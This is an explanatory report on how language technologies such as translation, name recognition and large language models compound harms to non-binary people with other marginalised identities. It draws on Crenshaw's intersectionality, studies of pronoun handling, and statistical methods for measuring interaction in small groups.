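# Compounded harms to non-binary people with intersecting identities in language technologies

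## What do non-binary, harm and intersectionality mean here?

Language technologies are computer systems that process or produce speech and text, such as translation services, dictation software, content filters and chatbots. Many of them treat gender as a choice between man and woman, so they often fail non-binary people, whose gender is not exclusively either. Compounded harm is harm to people with two or more marginalised identities that is greater than, or different in kind from, what you would expect from each identity alone. For example, a non-binary refugee who fills in medical forms through machine translation may encounter gender errors in the translation every week, while a non-binary native speaker hardly ever does. The vocabulary for such cases comes from gender research, computer science and American discrimination law.

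### Gender, pronouns and names

Gender identity is a person's own sense of their gender. Gender expression is how a person shows gender outwardly, through hair, clothing or mannerisms. Sex refers to bodily traits such as chromosomes, hormones and reproductive organs. *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the three because people learn to infer one from another, often wrongly. Software that guesses a user's gender from a first name makes the same kind of inference.

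The economists Carpenter, Feir and colleagues (2026), in *Nonbinary and Transgender Identities and Earnings*, define non-binary people as those who do not exclusively identify as men or women, and transgender people as those whose gender differs from their sex assigned at birth. Cisgender people are those whose gender matches it. The word "exclusively" means that non-binary people can include someone who is partly a man, or a woman on some days. *Mental health of non-binary youth*, a review of psychiatric research, lists several non-binary identities: a bigender person has more than one gender, an agender person has none or a neutral one, and a genderfluid person's gender changes over time. *Beyond She and He*, a framework for research on gender-neutral pronouns, notes that non-binary people differ in expression, such as outward appearance, as well as identity.

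"Non-binary" covers many gender identities rather than a single third gender beside man and woman. One respondent told Dev and colleagues that treating it as a distinct third gender erases people. A Western, English-language scheme also cannot accurately describe the identities of the muxes of Oaxaca in Mexico or the jogappas of Karnataka in India, and Dev and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own. Researchers who count people, as in a census, still need an umbrella term, but an average over everyone it covers can hide large differences.

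Some non-binary people call themselves transgender and some do not. The Gender Census (2024), an online survey of people whose gender does not fit neatly into female or male, drew 48,645 participants; 60.4% chose the word "nonbinary" for themselves and 44.7% chose "trans". A volunteer runs the survey and promotes it through social media and word of mouth (Gender Census, 2025), so these percentages may not hold for people who did not take part. *Non-Binary Clients' Experiences of Psychotherapy* interviewed 25 non-binary people in Italy, 13 of whom called themselves trans. A study of transgender people therefore misses many non-binary people and includes many trans men and trans women who are not non-binary. A study of LGBTQ+ people (lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender, queer and others) covers an even broader group.

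A language system can use someone's stated pronouns to refer to them, but it cannot reliably infer their gender from those pronouns. In Dev and colleagues' survey of 19 non-binary people familiar with AI, 84.2% used they/them, 26.3% she/her and 15.8% he/him, and nearly a third used more than one set. Some people who use they/them are not non-binary, and the same person may accept "she" at work but go by "they" everywhere else. Pronoun use also depends on the language. Italian marks gender throughout its grammar and has no established neutral pronoun. Of the 25 Italian participants, 15 used more than one pronoun, five used only "he" and two used only "she".

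Neopronouns are newer third-person pronouns such as xe/xem or ze/hir. The Trevor Project's *Pronoun Usage and Mental Health Impacts of Pronoun Respect*, a brief on transgender and non-binary young people, also includes it/its. The brief uses the label "nonbinary pronouns" for they/them and for combinations such as she/they. This label is convenient, but it encourages readers to infer gender from pronouns, which is unreliable in practice.

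A trans or non-binary person may choose a new name, and their birth name is then called a deadname. Dev and colleagues observe that many non-binary chosen names in Western countries are also common nouns or nature words, have unusual spellings, or consist of a single letter. Software trained on older text may also fail to recognise these as names.

Misgendering means referring to someone with a gendered word that does not match their gender. Erasure means treating a group as nonexistent or invalid. A sign-up form that offers only "male" and "female" does both, because it has no option for non-binary people, and any who complete it have to misgender themselves.

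### The systems and two kinds of harm

Machine translation translates text from one language to another. Speech recognition turns speech into text. Named entity recognition finds the names in a text and labels them as people, places or organisations. Coreference resolution works out which words refer to the same person or thing, such as "Sam" and "they" in "Sam lost the keys and they called a locksmith". A toxicity filter scores text for abuse, so that a platform can hide or remove abusive text. A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, is trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then write, answer questions, translate or label names on request.

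Most people never meet named entity recognition under that name. They meet a résumé scanner that has it inside, and that is where the distinction between two kinds of harm becomes useful. A representational harm lies in how a system portrays, names or ignores a group. An allocational harm occurs when a system withholds a resource or an opportunity, such as a job, a visa or medical care. Dev and colleagues gave their respondents a public demonstration of named entity recognition to try, and the system failed to recognise "A Boyd" as a person. Failing to register someone's name as a person's name is a representational harm. Suppose an employer's résumé scanner now relies on the same software and throws out applications that seem to have no name on them. The applicant has lost a chance at a job, and the harm is allocational. (The respondents offered the scanner as something that could happen.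 They were not reporting a known case.)

There is less agreement about how much allocational harm language systems cause. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023), a study of image tagging, argues that vision and language systems are less prone to it because they do not typically allocate opportunities or resources. That seems fair for image taggers but fits poorly with language systems that screen résumés or decide insurance claims. Dev and colleagues' respondents were already worried about both uses in 2021.

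*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language systems. Thirty of them gave allocational harm as a motivation, but only four proposed a technique for measuring or reducing it. One reason is that tests of a model's performance are easier to build than tests of how its text affects people, as *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) points out. The same paper describes representational harms as often contributing to allocational ones, but they also matter in themselves. Blodgett and colleagues argue that language helps to keep social hierarchies in place, so a system that demeans a group or leaves it out does damage even if nobody loses a job.

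A standard example of representational harm involves a combination of race and gender. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* cites the finding that a search engine returned pornographic websites for "Black girls" but not for "white girls". Legal scholars had been arguing about such combinations of identities since the 1980s.

### Crenshaw and the General Motors case

Intersectionality is the study of how systems of power such as racism and sexism act together and create situations that neither explains alone. The American legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, argued that courts, feminist theory and antiracist politics all treated discrimination as running along a single axis, either race or sex. Judges tended to picture the victims of race discrimination as Black men or better-off Black people, and the victims of sex discrimination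 as white women. Black women fit neither picture well, and Crenshaw held that adding them to the existing framework would not help, because other people's experiences had shaped it.

Crenshaw's first example is a lawsuit that five Black women brought against General Motors and their union after losing their jobs at a car plant in St. Louis. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set out the facts in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977). Before 1970 the plant employed one Black woman, a janitor. The other women worked in the "cushion room", where workers made seats and upholstery, and none of them was Black. From 1970 to 1973 the plant hired 154 Black women, 137 of them in 1973. When a recession followed, the plant cut its workforce by about a quarter in January 1974, from 8,561 to 6,378, laying off the most recently hired workers first. Every Black woman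 in production lost her job.

The rule protected people with seniority. It mentioned neither race nor sex, but Black women had no seniority because the plant had hired them too late to earn any.

The five women sued as Black women. In 1976 the trial court ruled that they could claim race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both", and considered the two claims separately. The sex claim failed partly because General Motors had hired women before the Civil Rights Act of 1964 took effect, though Crenshaw points out that those women were white. The judge thought the women had a viable race claim and wanted it joined to another race suit against the company. When the judge in that suit refused, the first judge dismissed the claim without deciding whether it was right. People often say, wrongly, that he rejected it because the plant employed Black men.

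The women had opposed combining the suits because theirs was not purely a race claim. The plant had hired Black men and white women, so neither a race claim based on its treatment of Black workers generally nor a sex claim based on its treatment of women generally could prove that the company had shut out Black women.

On appeal, the Eighth Circuit did not endorse all of the trial court's reasoning. It upheld part of the result on other grounds, after two new Supreme Court decisions, and sent part of the case back. Crenshaw acknowledges that other courts had found Black women protected under the Act, but she objects that even those courts treated a Black woman's claim as a special case and a white woman's as the ordinary one.

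In a second case, Moore v. Hughes Helicopter, the court treated Black women as too different from white women to represent them, whereas the first court had treated the two groups as interchangeable. Moore, a Black woman, complained that the company had passed her over for promotion, and she had figures showing a large gap between men and women in supervisory jobs. The court would not let her represent all women because she had complained as a Black woman. She could then use only the statistics on Black women, and those numbers were too small to prove her case.

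Crenshaw knew that objecting to both would look inconsistent, and answered with an analogy to traffic. Cars enter an intersection from several directions, and someone hurt there may have been hit by one car or several. It is not always possible to tell which. Similarly, a Black woman may suffer discrimination much as white women do, much as Black men do, or in both ways together. She may also suffer it specifically as a Black woman, in a form that is not the sum of the other two. Today's definition of compounded harm therefore covers harm that differs in kind as well as harm that is greater, though researchers disagree about how to calculate the increase.

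Crenshaw wanted discrimination law to start from the people with the most burdens and work upwards. In *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023) accordingly describe intersectionality as both inquiry into structures of oppression and action against them, and they criticise AI researchers for mostly reducing it to comparisons between subgroups.

### The same gap in a software test

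Even as a matter of counting, though, the General Motors problem turns up in software almost unchanged. Imagine a company that tests a name recogniser on 1,000 people, with these (invented) results:

| Group | People | Names missed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men and women | 720 | 36 | 5% |
| Black men and women | 180 | 9 | 5% |
| White non-binary people | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| Black non-binary people | 20 | 6 | 30% |

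The company never sees this table, because it runs one test by gender and another by race. The gender test shows that the recogniser misses 5% of men's and women's names and 10% of non-binary people's. The race test shows that it misses 5% of white people's names and 7.5% of Black people's. The company would probably conclude that it has two modest problems. If it added both gaps to the 5% baseline, it would estimate an error rate of 12.5% for Black non-binary people, but the actual rate is 30%.

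The separate tests also make it look as if the recogniser does worse on white non-binary people and on Black men and women. In this example, it treats all of them exactly as well as it treats white men and women, and the whole gap comes from 20 people. An engineer who tried to fix "the non-binary problem" using the names of white non-binary people would find no gap.

Breaking the results down by both race and gender reveals the 30% error rate, but the group is small, as in Moore's case. With 20 people, each missed name changes the error rate by five percentage points, so the result could be due to chance.

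Non-binary people face a further difficulty that the Black women at General Motors did not. The court's categories of "women" and "Black workers" both at least included Black women. If a test records gender only as male or female, a Black non-binary person is either left out of the gender results or recorded under the wrong gender, and combining the race and gender data afterwards cannot show that the person is non-binary.

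Surveys can have the same gap. None of the 19 respondents to Dev and colleagues' survey was Black, Indigenous or Latinx, and only two were people of colour, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. All 25 participants in the Italian study were white.

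## How do language systems fail non-binary people in general?

Language systems fail non-binary people at several stages, from training to output. Training text contains few examples of words such as the neopronoun "xe". Software breaks those rare words into pieces, models form weak or hostile associations with them, and the output misgenders people. That output may then become training text. By 2025 the best models had largely learned to use a neopronoun when told to, but they still often changed "they" to "he" or "she" when rewriting text. A 2026 study found that models linked transgender people with negative words.

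Most of the evidence comes from tests of English pronouns, which are an imperfect guide to who is non-binary.

### Rare words, cut into pieces

Dev and colleagues counted pronouns in the English Wikipedia of March 2021, which contained 4.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). "He" occurred over 15 million times, "she" 4.8 million and "they" 4.9 million, though many uses of "they" were plural. "Ze" occurred 7,400 times, "xe" 4,500 and "ey" 2,900. That is more than 3,000 uses of "he" for every "xe", and the true ratio is even higher because most occurrences of the rare words were not pronouns. "Xe" was usually the name of an organisation, and "ze" was usually a Polish word.

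The Non-Binary Wiki, an online encyclopedia, has better examples, but its entries are mostly short biographies with little sentence variety, and Western cultures dominate them.

Rarity also puts neopronouns at a disadvantage before a model starts learning, when a program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens. The common method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent adjacent pair until the vocabulary reaches a set size. This leaves frequent words whole and rare ones in pieces. In *Tokenization Matters*, Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues (2023) found that "him" and "her" stayed whole while "xem" became "x" and "em". Forms of "he" and "she" averaged 1.20 pieces, compared with 1.87 for neopronouns. Because a piece like "em" also appears in many common words, much of what a model learns about it is unrelated to pronouns.

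The same researchers tested Pythia, a family of open research models. Each prompt stated a person's pronouns and left a blank where one of them belonged. The largest version tested chose the correct pronoun 78.5% of the time for "he", 66.6% for "she" and 0.3% for "xe". It also treated "xe" as if it were not a pronoun. When the choices included sentences with and without a stray "the" or "these" before the pronoun, it picked an ungrammatical one 92.8% of the time for "xe" and less than 4% for "he" and "she".

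Pronouns with more grammatical errors also had more misgendering. That correlation alone cannot show that splitting neopronouns into pieces contributes to misgendering, since the pronouns' rarity could cause both. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. After further training on text with neopronouns, accuracy was 14.1% with the ordinary tokeniser and up to 58.4% with one that kept the pronouns whole.

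### Weak and hostile associations

Models store words as lists of numbers. GloVe, an older method, computes a word's list from the words that occur near it, so words used in similar ways end up close together. In Dev and colleagues' GloVe model, trained on Wikipedia, the nearest neighbours of "he" included "his" and "man", and those of "she" included "her" and "woman". For the neopronouns "xe" and "ze", the results were different. The nearest neighbours of "xe" were "xa", "gtx", "xf", "tl" and "py", and those of "ze" included fragments such as "zo" and "lvovic".

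Researchers usually look for gender bias by checking whether a model links men with engineering and women with nursing. In one model, "doctor" scored 0.809 with "man", 0.791 with "woman" and 0.037 with "nonbinary", on a scale where 1 is the closest possible match. The model had learned very little about the word "nonbinary", so the near-zero score is not a sign of fairness.

The hostile associations are harder to interpret. Among a set of adjectives, those closest to "man" included "great" and "good", those closest to "transman" included "dishonest" and "careless", and those closest to "transwoman" included "unkind" and "arrogant". Another test measured how binary and non-binary vocabulary differed in their associations with pleasant words ("joy", "peace") and unpleasant ones ("agony", "evil"). The difference was 0.916, where zero would mean no difference. However, the "non-binary" list included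 "transgender" and "queer", so the result covers a much broader group than non-binary people.

The evidence that GloVe learned little about non-binary people is stronger than the evidence that it learned something hostile. The neighbours of "agender" and "genderfluid" included "negrito", which means "little Black", and this seems to combine gender and race. But the same lists included "farmgirl" and "supercouple", and you would expect odd neighbours for words that are rare in a model's training data.

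Toxicity filters provide clearer evidence of hostility, though it again concerns LGBTQ+ people in general. *Queer NLP*, a review of 86 papers by Weber, Wang and colleagues, describes several studies in which classifiers marked words like "gay", "trans" and "queer" as toxic even in neutral or positive sentences.

### The wrong pronoun in 2021

Dev and colleagues tested whether poor associations led to misgendering by BERT, an early language model that fills gaps in text. In a typical item, Alex went to the salon for "their" appointment, and BERT had to fill in the first word of "___ got a haircut". The researchers repeated this with 919 names that had little statistical link to either men or women.

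BERT supplied "he" after "his" 86.1% of the time, "she" after "her" 78.5% and "they" after "their" only 52.1%. It never supplied "xe" or "ze".

Two details of the test may have exaggerated these gaps. The researchers attribute the low neopronoun scores to BERT's vocabulary, which did not contain "xe" or "ze" as whole words. Also, one of the sentences to complete was "___ was feeling sick", where "they" would be ungrammatical because it takes "were".

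A separate experiment found that BERT had trouble telling singular "they" from plural "they". The researchers trained one classifier to separate the two uses and another to separate "he" from plural "they", then tested both on new sentences with plural "they". The singular/plural classifier was right 67.7% of the time, and the "he"/"they" classifier 83.3%. If software reads a singular "they" as a team, the person can lose credit for their work.

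### What newer models get right

Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Do They Understand Them?*, updated a 2023 test called MISGENDERED, which states a person's pronouns and asks a model to fill a gap. In the original study, models averaged 75.9% on "he" and "she", 31.0% on "they" and 7.6% on neopronouns. Most of those models were small or old, and the ChatGPT of March 2023 already managed about 75% on the less common neopronouns. The update tested five models in their July 2025 versions, without giving them worked examples:

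| Model | "He" | "They" | Eight neopronouns, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 98.2% | 95.3–98.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90.2% | 99.1% | 92.9–100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.3% | 94.2% | 64.9–85.4% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8% | 64.4% | 49.1–73.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0% | 24.0% | 1.2–70.0% |

For the top two models, the gap between "he" and neopronouns has nearly closed on this task, and Claude did better on "xe" than on "he". The two Qwen models still had a clear gap. DeepSeek seems to have had trouble with the task itself, since it failed on "he" too, and a few worked examples raised its score on "they" to 99.7%.

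Tang and colleagues also asked models to infer a person's gender from a sentence containing a name and a pronoun. DeepSeek answered "non-binary" for 99.5% of people with neopronouns and female names, but for only 70.1% of those with male names, so the name sometimes outweighed the pronoun. However, the test itself counts "male" as the right answer for "he", which would be wrong for a non-binary person who uses "he".

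Filling a gap is also much easier than writing freely. In *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025) had 22 models continue a text that used one of 11 sets of pronouns, and measured how many of the pronouns in the continuation came from the same set. Claude 4 Sonnet had the best average, 75%, and GPT-4o had 73%. Some mismatches may not be misgendering, because the count includes pronouns for other people in the story. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored badly partly because nearly half of its continuations had no pronouns.

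The choice of test method can change the result even for the same model and item. In *Agree to Disagree?*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) converted three existing tests so that each could run both as gap-filling and as free writing. Across six models, the two versions gave conflicting results about whether the model had misgendered someone on 20.2% of items, and on 24.2% of those with "xe". They also read 2,400 generated texts and found behaviour that a pronoun count misses, such as avoiding pronouns, commenting on them, or adding gendered nouns. A score of 98% on gap-filling is therefore a poor guide to how often a chatbot will misgender someone in a letter.

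### "They" still turns into "he" or "she"

In *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) tested a task closer to ordinary use. In April 2025, they had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite 640 short English texts, such as messages and emails, as journalism or as comedy. The models changed the person's gender in under 5% of cases when the original used "he" or "she", but commonly introduced one of those pronouns when the original used "they" or no pronoun. The added pronouns followed stereotypes, such as "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor.

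One email referred to a "Mrs. Thompson" as "they" throughout. GPT-4o's version changed this to "she" but kept "they" in a quotation from a colleague. Gemini sometimes treated singular "they" as plural, changing a neighbour called Mr. Jackson to "the Jacksons". The main test excluded neopronouns because the models already handled "they" poorly.

The original emails did not state anyone's gender, so some of these changes may have been correct by chance. For a person who uses "they", each change would be misgendering, even though the model's input contained the right pronoun.

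Models also guess a person's gender when they have no pronoun to copy. Shan and colleagues asked models to continue openings such as "My friend is a doctor". No model used a neopronoun, which is not much of a fault, since few people would use "xe" for a stranger without being told to. The scarcity of "they" matters more, because using it would have avoided the guess. In texts about occupations, "they" rarely made up more than 10% of the pronouns. Claude 4 Sonnet used "she" 72% of the time, "he" 26% and "they" 2%.

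Comprehension is no longer the main problem. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked people and models to sort 174 uses of "they" from Reddit into plural, generic (as in "any expert worth their salt") and singular for one specific person. The best model, Kimi K3, got 94.5% right, compared with 86.2% for a majority vote of the human annotators. Specific singular "they" was still the model's hardest category, though it did no worse on it than a selected group of the better annotators. That category includes both non-binary people and people whose gender the writer did not know or mention.

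### Bias that direct questions miss

Current models tend to endorse equal treatment when asked directly. In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*, Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026) looked for bias indirectly by having seven models pair positive and negative words with either "transgender" or "cisgender", in English and Spanish. The bias score adds the share of "transgender" pairings that were negative to the share of "cisgender" pairings that were positive, then subtracts 1. Zero means no bias, and a score above zero means bias against transgender people. Most scores were above zero in both languages, with consistent bias in words about appearance, risk and truthfulness.

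The researchers then had the models act as medical schedulers and give a single appointment to either a transgender or a cisgender patient. Most models favoured cisgender patients for gynaecology and breast care, although a trans man may need a gynaecologist as much as a cisgender woman does. The OpenAI and Gemini models favoured transgender patients for HIV tests and mental health care. Giving both patients equally urgent symptoms reduced the bias but did not remove it.

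A clinic that used such a scheduler would turn an association into an allocational harm. However, the forced choice is artificial, and the study compares transgender with cisgender people, so its results may not hold for non-binary people. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) does include non-binary people. It measured how changing a gender marker affected the accuracy of models' moral judgements, and most of the statistically significant effects involved the non-binary marker.

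### The cycle of erasure

Dev and colleagues propose that such failures form a loop:

1. Systems trained on text that treats gender as binary reproduce its misgendering and erasure.
2. People take the output as a source of truth.
3. Writers absorb these ideas and leave non-binary characters out or make them stereotypes, while other models learn the same patterns.
4. The new text makes the erasure worse, and the cycle starts again.

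Their experiments address only the first step. They found that the input text and the output associations and predictions were skewed, but they did not vary the text to see whether the output changed. For the steps that involve readers and writers, they rely on other people's research.

The rewriting test suggests a shorter route that does not depend on anyone's beliefs. If someone sends the rewritten Mrs. Thompson email, the written record gains a "she" in place of a "they." Kotek and colleagues did not investigate whether enough of this text reaches later training data to matter.

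The loop can be broken, since the best models improved on neopronouns between 2023 and 2025. People's writing can change too. Weber and colleagues cite a study of Twitter and Reddit in which gender-neutral words such as "partner" and "folks" became steadily more common. If the loop does operate, it probably harms non-binary people outside Western cultures the most, because even the Non-Binary Wiki has little text about them.

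## What does it mean for harms to compound, and how can it be measured?

To tell whether a harm compounds, researchers need to compare it with the harm they would expect if a person's identities had independent effects. They calculate the expected harm by either adding or multiplying the separate effects, and the two methods can give opposite answers for the same data. A combination of identities can also lead to a different kind of harm, or harm can build up because one identity makes a person rely more on a system that works poorly for people with the other. Sometimes the effects of two identities offset each other. Groups of non-binary people with a second marginalised identity are usually too small for researchers to measure these patterns well, and statistical models that pool information across groups only partly solve the problem.

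### More than the sum, or more than the product

Imagine a phone system that transcribes callers' names, with these (invented) error rates:

| Callers | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Men and women, native speakers | 4% |
| Non-binary people, native speakers | 7% |
| Men and women, second-language speakers | 10% |
| Non-binary people, second-language speakers | 15% |

Being non-binary adds 3 percentage points to the baseline error rate of 4%, perhaps because chosen names are often unusual. Speaking English as a second language adds 6 points. If the effects were additive, non-binary second-language speakers would have an error rate of 13%. Their actual rate is 15%, so the combined harm is two points greater than the sum of the separate effects.

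But being non-binary also multiplies the baseline by 1.75, and speaking English as a second language multiplies it by 2.5. If the effects multiply, the expected rate is 17.5%, and 15% is lower than that. With correct arithmetic, one analyst could report that the two identities compound and another that they partly cancel out.

The gap between the two expectations is the product of the two increases divided by the baseline, which here is 3 × 6 ÷ 4 = 4.5 points. If both identities make a difference, this gap is not zero, so the joint rate must differ from at least one of the expectations. Statisticians call such a difference an interaction. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) points out that reporting an interaction on some scale is relatively uninteresting, since it means only that both factors have some effect.

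Their main example uses data on lung cancer, smoking and asbestos. The risk of lung cancer was 1.1 in 1,000 for people with neither exposure, 6.7 for non-smokers exposed to asbestos, 9.5 for smokers not exposed to it and 45 for smokers who were. Adding the separate effects gives an expected risk of about 15 in 1,000, and multiplying them gives about 58. The actual risk for people with both exposures was about three times the first figure but well below the second.

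VanderWeele and Knol recommend looking at both scales, but they consider the additive one more relevant to public health because it shows where an intervention would help the most people. In the phone system example, suppose the company can remove the extra errors that come from speaking a second language, but only for 1,000 callers. If it chooses men and women, their error rate falls from 10% to 4%, which prevents 60 errors. If it chooses non-binary people, the rate falls from 15% to 7%, which prevents 80. Choosing by ratio would wrongly favor men and women, because their error rate falls by a factor of 2.5, compared with about 2.1 for non-binary people.

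Another weakness of ratios is that the conclusion can depend on whether you count failures or successes. The phone system transcribes 96%, 93%, 90% and 85% of names correctly in the four groups. Multiplying the separate effects on these success rates gives an expected 87.2% for the last group, so 85% is worse than expected. With error rates, the same method made the result look better than expected. Adding the separate effects gives the same expectation either way, 13% wrong or 87% right.

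A harm that fails the additive test can still be serious. If the joint error rate had been exactly 13%, there would be no excess, but non-binary second-language speakers would still face more than three times the baseline rate. Large but additive differences seem to be common in health research. *Understanding unequal ageing* describes emerging evidence of large health differences between combinations of groups, most of which come from additive effects.

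The size of the excess can also be a poor guide to who is worst off. *The compounding burden of disability in Mexico* used a census sample of 10.7 million people, large enough to detect small differences. Among Indigenous women with disabilities, 19.8% had no social security coverage, 1.6 points more than the 18.2% expected from adding the separate effects of disability, Indigenous identity and sex. Among Indigenous men with disabilities, the excess was only 0.6 points, but 22.1% had no coverage.

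Both methods need rates for all four groups, which some studies of language technology lack. In *Invisible Influences*, Arimanda and Muthiah (2026) gave language models personas, such as a Black woman with a disability, and compared the answers with those given without a persona. They included no matching personas with only one of these identities, so the comparison cannot separate compounding from the effect of a single identity.

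### Harms that differ in kind

Some harms affect only people who have both identities, so they can't be measured by adding or multiplying the rates of harm for each identity alone. Suppose a translation system changes a non-binary asylum seeker's "they" to "she" halfway through their statement. This misgenders them, as it would in any document, but it could also make an official think that the statement describes two people or that the applicant has changed their story. A native-born non-binary person does not face that risk, and neither does an asylum seeker whose pronouns the system gets right.

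Evans, Leckie and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction in *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity*. Some disadvantages are unique to a combination of identities, such as a form of discrimination aimed specifically at Black women. Others affect other people too, but the combination changes how likely someone is to face them. Evans and colleagues distinguish both from a statistical interaction, which measures the effect of such experiences on one outcome. A study can therefore find no interaction even though the experiences are real, and they argue that such a result neither proves nor disproves intersectionality.

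Counting errors can miss this kind of harm completely. A tester who counts wrong pronouns would record one error in the email and one in the asylum statement, regardless of the consequences. To measure the harm, someone has to find out what happened to the document afterwards, which usually means asking the people involved.

### The same error rate, forty times the harm

Two people can use the same system, with the same error rate, and suffer very different amounts of harm because one uses it more often or has less chance of catching its mistakes. The number of harms is roughly the number of uses, times the error rate, times the share of errors that nobody catches.

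Suppose a translation service gets a non-binary person's gender wrong in 10% of uses. A native speaker uses it 20 times a year, mostly for messages to friends abroad, and misses 20% of the errors, which comes to 20 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.4 harms a year. A recent immigrant uses it 200 times a year, for letters to landlords, schools and doctors, and misses 80% of the errors because they cannot read the output well enough to check it. That comes to 16 harms a year, forty times as many. Testing the software alone would not reveal this difference, because its error rate is the same for both users.

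Now suppose the service also gets the gender of men and women wrong, but in only 1% of uses:

| Harms per year | Native speaker | Recent immigrant |
|---|---|---|
| Man or woman | 0.04 | 1.6 |
| Non-binary person | 0.4 | 16 |

Adding the separate effects of being non-binary and being an immigrant predicts about 2 harms a year for a non-binary immigrant, but the actual figure is 16. Multiplying the effects predicts exactly 16, so an analyst using ratios would report no compounding. This always happens when one identity changes only people's exposure to errors and the other changes only the error rate. It is probably the best reason not to rely on ratios alone when studying language technology.

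The calculation counts every uncaught error as one harm, although a wrong pronoun in a medical record may matter more than one in a message to a landlord. It also treats an error that someone catches as harmless, but people may be hurt when they notice that software has misgendered them, and correcting the text takes time. Most importantly, some of the inputs are hard to get. Developers can measure an error rate by running sentences through a system, but they would have to study users to learn how often people depend on it and whether they can check the result.

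### When identities offset each other

People with two marginalised identities do not always face more harm than the separate effects of each would suggest. Social psychologists proposed one explanation in 2008, called intersectional invisibility. People tend to picture a typical woman as white and straight, and a typical Black person as a straight man. Someone with several marginalised identities fits none of these pictures well. They may therefore escape some of the prejudice aimed at a group's typical members, but they are also easier to overlook in history, politics and law, as the women who sued General Motors found.

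*Intersectional invisibility* (Sternberg, Badea and colleagues) tested whether people have trouble remembering what someone with multiple marginalised identities said. In three experiments with 397 participants in total, people made more errors about the statements of North African gay men when they personally believed that being gay and being North African were highly incongruent. This suggests that invisibility depends on the observer's beliefs as well as on the number of marginalised identities. The experiments concerned gay men, so they give only indirect support for applying the theory of intersectional invisibility to non-binary people.

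Something similar could happen in a language model, although the cause would be missing text rather than a person's memory. If the training data contained many stereotypes about Black men and about white non-binary people but hardly mentioned Black non-binary people, Black non-binary people might get the best score on a test for hostile associations. Like Dev and colleagues' near-zero score for "nonbinary" and "doctor", that result would reflect a lack of training data rather than fairness. An apparent offset in a hostility test may therefore be a sign of erasure, and testers would need to check whether the model can recognise and describe the group.

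### Why small groups defeat measurement

A sample gives only an estimate of the true error rate, and smaller samples give less precise estimates. The usual formula for the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the error rate and n is the number of people. At an error rate of 10%, the margin is about 2 percentage points with 1,000 people and about 13 points with 20.

With 20 people, the range would be −3% to 23%. An error rate can't be negative, and the formula is known to work badly for groups this small. A better method, the Wilson interval, gives roughly 3% to 30%. A company with that result could not tell whether its system worked well or badly for the group.

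Compounding is even harder to detect than a high error rate, because the calculation uses four rates and each has its own margin of error. In the phone system example, the excess over the sum was two points. If the company had tested 1,000 people in every group, the margin on that excess would be about 3.5 points, so the data would be consistent with no compounding. Reducing the margin to two points would take about 3,100 people in each group. With 1,000 people in each of three groups but only 20 non-binary second-language speakers, the margin would be about 16 points.

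Each identity a researcher adds divides the sample into smaller groups. Evans and colleagues simulated data for 33,000 people and divided them into 384 combinations of two sexes, three racial or ethnic groups, and four levels each of education, income and age. Although the average was 86 people per combination, 37 combinations had fewer than 10. Adding a non-binary category would have created another 192 combinations, most of them probably tiny.

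Merging small groups makes estimates more precise, but even an accurate average for "non-binary people of colour" may not describe anyone's situation well.

### How MAIHDA borrows strength across groups

Health researchers have developed a compromise called multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy (MAIHDA). It treats each combination of identities as a separate stratum but uses the whole data set to estimate each one.

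A MAIHDA model estimates a general effect for each identity. To estimate the effect of being Black, for example, it uses data from Black people of every gender, age and income. It combines these effects into an expected value for each stratum. The interaction effect is the difference between that expected value and the stratum's own value. In Evans and colleagues' example, the MAIHDA model needs 13 coefficients, while a conventional model with every possible interaction would need 384.

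The model then decides how far to trust the data from each stratum. In its simplest form, the estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = R × observed value + (1 − R) × expected value

R is the reliability of the stratum's data, between 0 and 1:

R = V / (V + W/n)

Here V is the variance of the strata around their expected values, W is the variance among individuals within a stratum, and n is the number of people in the stratum. When n is large, R is close to 1 and the estimate stays near the observed value. As n gets smaller, R falls and the model pulls the estimate towards the expected value, an effect statisticians call shrinkage.

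The invented name recogniser has an error rate of 30% for 20 Black non-binary people, against an expected 12.5%. If strata typically differ from their expected values by about 3 percentage points, V is 0.0009. If W is 0.09, the variance for a 10% error rate, R is about 0.17 and the model's estimate is 15.4%. If the recogniser had missed 300 names out of 1,000, R would be about 0.91 and the estimate 28.4%.

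This is sensible if the 30% was a fluke, because it keeps researchers from overreacting to every bad result in a tiny group, but if the 30% was real, the estimate leaves out most of the harm. Evans and colleagues warn that when all the very small strata belong to one minoritised racial or gender group, the model's estimates for that group tend to be more conservative than for others. Non-binary people are usually in this position.

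Simulation studies have found accurate estimates with an average of only about 10 people per stratum, but Evans and colleagues note that researchers have not thoroughly investigated how widely this holds. In their view, MAIHDA reduces the problem of small numbers but does not eliminate it.

### Transgender adults in the Household Pulse Survey

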